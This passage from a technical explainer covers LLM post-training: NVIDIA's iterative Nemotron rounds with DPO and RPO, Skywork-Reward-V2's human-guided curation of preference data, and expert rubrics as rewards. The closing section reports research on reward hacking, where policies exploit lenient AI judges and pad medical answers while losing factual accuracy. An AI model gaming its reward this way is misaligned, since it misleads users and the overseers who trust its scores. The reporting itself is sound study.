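- The resulting model, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, was better than Mixtral and wrote a second, better set of data.
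- NVIDIA used the second set to fine-tune a later version of the base model, which gave 340B-Interm-2-Chat. It continued to generate and refine data in further rounds.

The student could surpass the teacher whose answers it copied because it already had more knowledge from pretraining, and the examples mainly had to show it how to use that knowledge in a conversation. The reward model also filtered out the teacher's weaker conversations.

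NVIDIA began preference tuning with DPO, which has a known weakness. Its loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. For example, the loss falls if training halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a quarter. NVIDIA saw both probabilities drop during training and, like Meta, added a small SFT loss on the preferred answer to counter this.

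NVIDIA then ran three rounds of its own method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which uses the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers. A gap of 0.2 gives the policy a target preference of σ(0.2), or 55%, while a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Apart from a constant, this is the soft-label loss from Constitutional AI, applied directly to the policy. It stops the policy from unlearning an answer that scored only slightly lower than the other.

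| Stage | Conversation (MT-Bench) | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | 7.99 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement came in the first RPO round, and later rounds raised some scores and lowered others. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. NVIDIA built training prompts from the same set of instruction templates, so some of that gain probably came from practice with the test's format.

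Meta's reasoning implies that NVIDIA's reward model, trained on 10,000 human-rated items, should have become less accurate as the policies improved, and NVIDIA describes no later batch of human ratings. The training method may have limited this problem, because DPO and RPO learn from a fixed collection of answers, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes than it would have under PPO.

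### What people still do in 2025 and 2026

In more recent reports, models write and select most of the answers for SFT. People still build difficult tasks, check samples of the output, and compare answers to train the judge models.

NVIDIA trained its newer reward models on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor to HelpSteer2. Three to five people independently compared each pair of answers. Annotators for science questions had relevant degrees, and annotators for code had worked as software engineers. The researchers excluded pairs with strong disagreement from reward-model training. The preference data contains about 40,500 pairs, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), a reward-model paper that uses it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combined this dataset with synthetic safety data and public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots.

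That mixture trained a generative reward model, which writes an assessment of the answers before scoring them. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the data for its RLHF stage. Its judge compared every pair of answers the policy wrote to a prompt. With 16 answers, that would mean 120 comparisons per prompt, far too many for people to make during training. Reusing the data saves money, but the people who made the comparisons in it never saw the new policy's answers.

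Other developers still commission new annotation. The consortium behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, built its preference data with its own members and outside contractors. Before starting, every annotator rated and ranked 100 samples that already had gold labels. Cohere used annotators to evaluate the finished *Command A* (2025) against competing models. Their comparisons also showed that a final "polishing" stage had made the model considerably more competitive with GPT-4o.

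NVIDIA has automated much of the work that Meta's annotators did by talking to the models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) took opening prompts from real users. GLM-5, another developer's model, wrote several answers, and a reward model selected the best. GLM-5 then wrote the user's next question, following conversation strategies that NVIDIA's staff wrote by hand. Outside data vendors helped prepare search problems that take 50 to 100 searches to solve. For translated safety data, an automatic filter removed poor translations, and people checked the filter by reviewing only the highest- and lowest-scoring translations.

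NVIDIA still used repeated rounds to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, but with specialised teacher models, more than ten in all, scoring the answers. The student model wrote answers, and the teacher for the relevant field scored them word by word. NVIDIA then trained new teachers from the improved student and repeated the process, completing two cycles in total. People affected the cycle only through the data and judges that shaped the teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses the same technique for the larger of its two models, with one teacher specialising in alignment, and still includes an RLHF stage.

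Skills can still disappear between rounds, as Llama 2's rhyming did. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a multilingual model trained in three rounds. Its developers built a new reward model for the second round, mostly from their own data in Indian languages and partly from HelpSteer3's human comparisons, and used none in the third. The later rounds made the model better at following instructions about a given text in an Indian language, but destroyed its ability to extract information from texts in that language.

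### Does alternating help?

None of the Llama or Nemotron reports isolates the effect of alternating. Llama 2 improved from version to version. By V3 it beat ChatGPT more than half the time according to Meta's reward models, and with GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred Llama 2 only 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time. Each version was also trained on more human comparisons than the last, and Meta changed the training algorithm and the pool of answers over the five versions. It never trained a policy on the same number of comparisons collected all at once from the first model.

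From one NVIDIA generation to the next, the base model also improved along with the data, and the report credits both without dividing the gain between them. Comparing NVIDIA's scores with Meta's doesn't show whether NVIDIA's 10,000 human-rated items were as effective as Meta's much larger collection. Nemotron-4 340B scored higher than Llama 3 70B on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat requests (54.2 against 41.1), but lower on HumanEval (73.2 against 81.7), and it has nearly five times as many parameters.

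Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a newsletter article, counts five preference rounds for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nemotron, and suggests that the rounds are "likely mostly a practicality". Annotation companies deliver data in batches, and several small training runs are less risky than one large run at the end. This is compatible with Meta's explanation, but it makes the popularity of rounds weak evidence that they produce better models.

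Anthropic came closer to a fair test with the assistant it built before Constitutional AI. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset and another on the same total, with about 15,000 each from the original data, from rejection-sampled answers and from successively updated policies. Keeping the total the same separates the benefit of newer answers from the benefit of more labels. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits this project and Llama 2 with demonstrating that repeated rounds can significantly improve a model, but adds that outsiders lack full access to either project's data and training details. People labelled the comparisons in both of Anthropic's datasets, so the experiment can't show what model-written SFT data adds between rounds.

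A test of the full cycle would need to keep the base model, the number of human labels and the amount of synthetic data the same, and change only the timing of the annotation. The RLTHF study, which tested a method that sends people the labels an AI probably got wrong, did compare several rounds of annotation with one. Among the recent Nemotron work, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) isolates the effect of individual datasets by training the same model separately on each of five sets of tasks, built by experts for the data company Surge AI, and testing every version under identical conditions. The software-engineering set raised the score on one coding benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. This result measures how much one set of human-built tasks added to a strong model, but not whether tasks written by a model would have added as much.

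## Skywork-Reward-V2: human-checked examples that guide AI judges

Meta and NVIDIA paid people to judge answers from their own models. Skywork AI, part of the technology company Kunlun, instead collected 40 million preference pairs that other developers had published, and used a much smaller set of human labels to decide which of the published labels to trust. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the collection, SynPref-40M, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained eight reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs they kept.

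The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and in over 99% of them a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both. Pooling such data without checking it doesn't help. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of several dozen public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven reward-model benchmarks, half a point below the model trained on the best single dataset. Human labels didn't guarantee a good reward model either. The model trained on 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena scored highest on the benchmark built from such votes, but averaged only 61.7 overall.

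### Stage 1: using the reward model's mistakes to choose new pairs

The pipeline uses gold labels, which people have verified, and silver labels, which come from AI judges. Before anyone labels a pair, a language model describes it. The description gives the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, the qualities a user would want, and a short guideline for judging the pair. For the question about the South African president, the guideline might be that naming the current officeholder matters more than the amount of detail. People who checked 500 descriptions agreed with the type of task in 96% of cases and with the objectivity label in 87%, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

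The researchers started from an older Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. People verified some of the pairs, which became the first gold set, and AI judges labelled others, which became the first silver set. Eight iterations followed. In each one, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs. For every gold pair they calculated p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people had chosen. They then searched the unchecked pairs for similar ones. The number they took, k, depended on p:

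k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Suppose the reward model scores the outdated Zuma answer 0.85 higher than the correct Ramaphosa answer. Then p = σ(−0.85), or about 0.3, and the search returns eight similar pairs, perhaps other questions about who holds an office. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the search returns fewer pairs.

| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | p | 8 × (1 − p) | New pairs |
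|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 0.3 | not used, because the ranking is wrong | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

The rule treats all wrong rankings alike, and the number of new pairs drops straight from eight to four once p passes 0.5. Because of the rounding, even a confident correct ranking brings in one new pair, so the training data doesn't consist only of hard cases. The search compares the conversations and their descriptions but not the answers, so it can find more questions about officeholders more easily than other pairs in which a long answer misled the reward model.

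AI judges then label the new pairs, and the researchers use the human labels a second time to guide the judges. For each new pair, the researchers look up similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them in the judge's prompt, along with their human labels and guidelines. A judge comparing two answers about the prime minister of Japan might first see the South African pair, with a human label favouring the correct name.

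Several language models each judge every pair more than once. The researchers combine the verdicts within each model and then across models. Combining verdicts can't correct a preference for long answers that all the judges share, but a gold example in which people chose the short answer might.

Skywork-Reward-V2 adds the new human labels to the gold set and the new AI labels to the silver set, then begins the next iteration. Stage 1 produced roughly a million pairs. The search is for subjects on which the reward model is weak, unlike in RLTHF, which looks for mistakes in existing AI labels.

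### Stage 2: two reward models filter the rest

The other 39 million or so pairs received no human labels. Instead, two reward models from Stage 1 checked the pairs' published labels. One was the best model from the iterations, trained on silver labels and selected by its accuracy on gold ones. The other, the gold reward model, was trained only on pairs that people had verified.

A pair stays in the dataset if the gold reward model agrees with its published label and either the best reward model or the AI judges agree as well. Agreement means a probability above 0.5. Suppose the published label favours answer A. If the best reward model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the gold one gives it 0.6, the pair stays without being judged. If the best reward model gives A only 0.3 instead, the judges decide, again with gold examples in their prompts. If the gold reward model gives A 0.4, the pair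 is removed, even if the best reward model and the judges agree with the label. The judges, which take more compute, are therefore used only on pairs where the best reward model disagrees with the published label.

To test this filter, Liu and colleagues had people label random samples of the pairs it had kept and of those it had rejected. People agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept, and when it had rejected a label, they preferred the other answer 92% of the time. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, these figures fell to 71% and 60%. The gold reward model, which had learned only from human-verified pairs, reached 84% and 88% on its own, so it accounted for most of the filter's accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't report the sample sizes. If the 86% held for all 26 million curated pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels.

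A preference pair has only two possible winners, so reversing a label that is reliably wrong makes it useful. The researchers trained another version of their best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, using the 26 million curated pairs plus pairs from the discarded 14 million with their labels flipped. This version averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the original. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5%.

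The flipped version also had more training data, and the researchers didn't test adding the same number of pairs that had passed the filter. But more data alone probably doesn't explain the result. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than one trained on the seed data. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best open 70-billion-parameter one.

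### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline separately by changing how they curated one batch of pairs. When AI judges filtered the batch without any human examples, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people filtered it, the score rose by 2.3 points over the seed model's. Liu and colleagues report a further gain of 0.9 points from putting similar gold examples in the judges' prompts, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this came on top of the gain from human filtering or replaced part of it.

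These tests cover only the first of the eight iterations, because repeating the whole process for every variant would have taken too long. An appendix reports a longer comparison, in which the researchers curated the pairs from each iteration again using a reward model and AI judges, but no human labels or gold examples.

| Average benchmark score | Published labels | AI-only curation | Human-guided curation | AI-only, with flipped pairs | Human-guided, with flipped pairs |
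|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| After iteration 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| After iteration 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| After iteration 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 83.0 |

This is the best evidence in the paper for the value of human guidance. AI-only curation gained 2 points over the published labels after eight iterations, and human guidance added another 4.8. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as 8 to 9 points, but that figure includes the gain from adding flipped pairs to the human-guided data. Flipping added 4 points to the human-guided data and only 0.3 to the AI-only data. Reversing a label helps only if it was wrong, so the AI-only pipeline was apparently much worse at finding wrong labels.

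The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeding the judges, because the human-guided training data contained both the gold pairs and the AI labels that those pairs had guided. A reward model trained on the same gold pairs plus labels from unseeded judges would separate the two effects, but the longer comparison has no such version. The researchers also didn't use the money saved on human labels to buy more or better AI labels. They stopped the comparison after Stage 1, citing time and annotation costs, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been after 26 million pairs.

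A comparison of labels gives more direct support for using the gold examples. The researchers relabelled the gold pairs by several methods and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

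The examples of similar human decisions helped about as much on questions of taste as on questions of fact. They added 7 percentage points on subjective pairs and 6 on objective ones.

### Gold labels made with AI tools

Seeded AI judges agreed with the gold labels more often than people without AI tools did, because the gold labels came from people who used AI tools. These annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code. They could also consult models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For objective questions, a model had often marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. Annotators made the final decision and were not allowed to rely entirely on a model.

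Liu and colleagues measured how much this help mattered. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions. Training on each set improved a reward model that initially scored 71.0.

- With only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points.
- With the AI-written description and guideline as well, the gain was 1.1 points.
- With search and AI tools on top of that, it was 3.2 points.

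Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from bare human labels may not reflect a real improvement. The increase from 1.1 to 3.2 is much too large to explain this way. Someone comparing two answers about unfamiliar code can often find out which one works by having the code run, but can only guess from reading them.

The 3.2 points here and the 2.3 points for human filtering can't be compared directly, because they come from different experiments on different pairs. But the breakdown affects how to interpret both, since most of what the researchers call the gain from human curation depended on giving people guidelines, search and AI assistance. The AI judges in the early iterations had the guidelines, but the researchers list none of them as having web search. Some of people's advantage over the judges may therefore have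 come from search. The pipeline didn't add judges that could search the web until its final phase, and the paper has no test in which people and judges worked with the same tools.

AI tools can also pass their errors on to people. If annotators over-relied on the tools and accepted wrong suggestions, the gold labels would contain the same mistakes as the AI judges, and the judges' mistakes would be counted as correct. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

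The gold labels also leave out some of what people know about their own preferences. Annotators followed a guideline for each pair rather than simply choosing the answer they liked. They worked mainly on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels more consistent but may miss the preferences of minorities. A judge given these examples has little human guidance on cases where reasonable people disagree.

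### How many human labels, and at what cost

The paper gives no exact number of human labels. An appendix on budgeting puts it at fewer than 500,000 pairs. According to another appendix, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 in total. Each label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The total cost would be about $8,000 to $82,000 at the weekly rate, or $350,000 for 500,000 labels at the highest price.

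Either way, people verified at most 2% of the 26 million curated pairs, and perhaps less than half a percent. The true cost was higher than the price of the labels. Some of the researchers annotated pairs without extra pay, and the paper doesn't give the total cost of running the AI judges. It also doesn't report how often two annotators agreed about the same pair, which would show how noisy the gold labels are.

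### From reward model to policy

Liu and colleagues also used their reward models to train two small policies with reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over four chat benchmarks, on which AI judges grade the answers.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
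| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Both policies performed best when trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, slightly beating the official chat versions of the same base models (40.2 and 51.2). The Llama reward model also worked well for the Qwen policy, although Malik and colleagues had seen some reward models fail on policies from a different model family. The older 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama policy worse than it had been after SFT, so the better training data mattered.

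These runs don't show what the human labels contributed to that, because the researchers never trained a policy with a reward model whose data was curated only by AI. They also didn't have people compare the finished policies.

The paper's human evaluation tests the reward models themselves on a private set of human-labelled pairs. The best new model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version with 1.7 billion parameters agreed 71.0% of the time, less than either, even though it had beaten both by more than 4 points on the seven public benchmarks. A lead on those benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the private set contains or who labelled them.

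The judges used for annotation had also improved by the end of the project. Liu and colleagues combined all of them into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, practically the same as the 85.8 of the reward model trained without flipped pairs. The combined judge was better where answers are objectively right or wrong (87.8 against 80.0 on the difficult questions of JudgeBench), and the reward model was better at ignoring style. A small reward model also takes far less compute to run millions of times during training. But the combined judge's strength suggests that the gain from AI-only curation in the first iteration was just 0.1 points partly because the judges were weaker. The researchers say they lacked the resources to try fully automatic curation with the newest reasoning models.

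### How the reward models rank in 2026

Several comparisons from 2026 still put these reward models at or near the top, but some only repeat the original scores. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the Llama-3.1-8B version first among models that output a single score, with the same figures Liu and colleagues published. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model, probably the same one, has the highest average across three benchmarks, at 90.3. It is weaker at checking whether an answer follows precise instructions, scoring 64.1% compared with 81.9% for a method that grades answers against written criteria.

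Results on newer tests are more mixed. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. Language models wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits one request, and a casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Of 24 model configurations, the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 70.0%. The Llama-3.1-8B version, which had been 6.5 points ahead of it on the original benchmarks, was 2 points behind. When the models had to pick the best of all four answers, the leading ones were right only about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is consistent with the limits of the gold labels, which record one correct choice per pair and few differences of taste, but the other models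 tested had the same difficulty.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They looked for the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most strongly, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which model was right. Among ten reward models, the Llama-3.1-8B version came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. The Qwen3-8B version came seventh. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first, with 91.6% agreement.

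The test includes only pairs on which the models disagree, so these percentages are not ordinary accuracy. The ranking is still concerning, because errors of this kind can lead to reward hacking. Three researchers also labelled 200 of the pairs, and their majority label matched Claude's on 94.5% of them, so quirks in Claude's judgments can't explain much of the result.

Length may explain some of it. In one example, about what happens when a lemming jumps off a cliff, a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude the more detailed one. The Llama-3.1-8B version is very good at ignoring attractive style on RM-Bench, and it may have learned to mark down detail that people want. This is a guess based on a few published examples. The ranking also doesn't match the reinforcement learning results, where the new model produced better policies than the updated version of the 27-billion-parameter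 model that ranked first here.

None of these studies rebuilt the dataset with and without gold examples, so only Liu and colleagues have evidence that human-seeded judges work better than unseeded ones. Outside evidence for the quality of the curated data as a whole is stronger. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B scored 66.9 on RM-Bench after training on the older Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs, which served as the seed. The same base model scored 86.1 when Liu and colleagues trained it on their curated pairs. The 19-point gap reflects millions of additional pairs as well as the human checks, and the scores come from two teams with different training set-ups.

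## Rubrics as Rewards: experts write the criteria and a model grades

Skywork AI's annotators chose between two answers, and AI judges then worked from those choices. Experts can instead write a rubric for each prompt, which lists what a good answer must contain and gives each criterion a weight. A model then checks every answer to that prompt against the rubric. The judge in Constitutional AI also followed written instructions, but its 16 principles had to be general enough to cover every prompt. Because a rubric covers only one prompt, it can include details such as a specific drug and dose.

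### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A paediatrician writes three criteria for the answer:

- It tells the parent to take the baby to hospital now (weight 5).
- It asks whether the baby is feeding normally (weight 3).
- It warns against giving medicine without a doctor's advice (weight 2).

For each answer the policy writes, an AI judge sets c to 1 for every criterion the answer meets and to 0 for the others. The reward is the sum of the weights met divided by the sum of all weights:

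reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria is scored on the same scale as a prompt with 7.

Researchers usually feed these rewards into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If four answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the best has an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4.

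GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If the policy passes 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail 43% of the time. A rubric can still give those eight answers different scores, based on how close each came to passing.

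The experts write their criteria once, and the judge can apply them to new answers. People therefore don't have to label a new batch whenever the policy changes, which Meta's annotators had to do. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 2,400 in total. Over 50 steps, the judge checked 12,800 answers against these criteria, giving roughly 95,000 verdicts for about $12.

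### HealthBench: can a model apply physicians' criteria?

The largest published set of expert criteria comes from HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so physicians could penalize harmful content.

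GPT-4.1 grades the answers. To test it, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria and compared their verdicts with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these 60,896 physician verdicts. The verdicts cover only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the model applies the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

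The measure of agreement is macro F1, which averages the grader's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians marked 77% of the cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. Two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, and so did the model and a physician. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* reports a similar result on 411 oncology criteria, with 0.601 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.625 among physicians.

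Physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Few of them were consistently strict or lenient, since differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, about twice the rate where it raised no uncertainty (13.2%). Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with disagreement in 13.4% of those cases.

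Macro F1 doesn't separate noise from bias, so a grader that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with one another can still be a poor source of rewards. If the grader accepts any mention of a hospital as an instruction to go there, a policy can learn to mention hospitals without telling anyone to go.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model at the data company Scale AI. Human-written rubrics were scarce, so other models wrote most of them, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. Expert knowledge entered through a reference answer to each prompt, which the rubric-writing model read first, but some of these answers came from stronger models rather than experts.

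One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150 at first. The model wrote seven criteria from this answer. Two of the most important were the formula and the recommendation of 150, and a less important one was the reason for only partly correcting the acidosis.

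The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them in one of two ways. In the explicit version, it checked each criterion and the weighted sum gave the reward. In the implicit version, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared these with three simpler rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer
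- a rating from 1 to 10 with the reference answer
- a score on one list of general criteria, such as conciseness, for all prompts.

The implicit version did best overall. In medicine, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the policy trained on plain ratings. In science, it was up to 7% more accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The advantage over ratings with a reference answer was small, and the general criteria worked less well than rubrics for individual prompts.

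The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because that benchmark has known correct answers. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, which may have inflated the larger gain on HealthBench.

### What the experts added

In one set of experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics. They tested the policies on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

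| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 2.8 points higher than the one trained on rubrics a model wrote unaided. Giving the model a reference answer raised the score by 3.9 points, more than the physicians' rubrics did. The 1.1-point difference between the two best methods could be chance. But the test is scored with physician-written rubrics, which should have favoured the policy trained on physicians' rubrics, and that policy still didn't score higher.

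An expert with time for only one task might therefore do better to write a good answer than a list of criteria. The answer is also more useful as a source of criteria (35.9%) than as a text to imitate (20.4%).

In another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without any reference answer, and the policy scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. This weakens their conclusion that expert guidance is crucial, since a better model could supply part of what the experts added.

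Comparisons of the rubrics themselves show larger differences. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method for writing rubrics recovered only 53.8% of the human-written criteria, even though it started from general criteria people had curated. One human-written rubric required the answer to admit that the task was not feasible as stated. The model-written version instead checked for particular software libraries, so the judge accepted a misleading answer and rejected an honest one. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models miss the detailed clinical criteria in human-written rubrics. Showing them rubrics for similar prompts helps, much as similar gold pairs helped Skywork's judges. According to *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those written by GPT-5.1 and two other models.

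These differences matter less if the missing criteria have little effect on training. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels or rubrics. A model writes several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates sample answers, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Training on these rubrics produced a HealthBench result 4.5% better than training on rubrics from the strongest competing automatic method. The comparison didn't include physicians' rubrics, so it can't show whether automatic methods now match them.

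Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard used experts more cheaply. Their experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into one rubric with four criteria, and checked that a judge using it ranked the queries as the experts had. After training, the correct document appeared among the top three results up to 6% more often than with pass-or-fail rewards. The new reward also included an automatic measure of the search results, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

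### Higher scores, worse answers

In the example of the baby with a fever, an answer that never mentions hospital but meets the other two criteria still scores 0.5, even if it is ten pages long and contains several false statements. A policy that learns to write such answers is hacking the reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate reward hacking caused by judges that misapply the rubric from reward hacking caused by rubrics that leave things out. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models checked the verdicts but had no influence on training.

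GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, disagreed with the three stronger models on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. It was usually too lenient, wrongly accepting 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejecting 4.4%. The policy learned to exploit these errors. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

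A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. The judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the required fact. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

Better grading did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. The three strong models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

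The rubrics had encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 22.5% of the weight depended on correctness or omission. Experts evidently do more to penalise bad content, though most of their criteria also reward additions. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the model-written criteria about errors to avoid left their HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspected that models are bad at predicting which errors matter.

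Models gave all these verdicts, so the result doesn't establish that patients or doctors would prefer the original answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalize padding, which may explain some of the preference for the original model. It doesn't explain the loss of factual correctness as easily.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* tests for the same problem using criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench's individual criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' shared criteria, which the study calls appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. A model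 also graded these answers, but against requirements that physicians had written.

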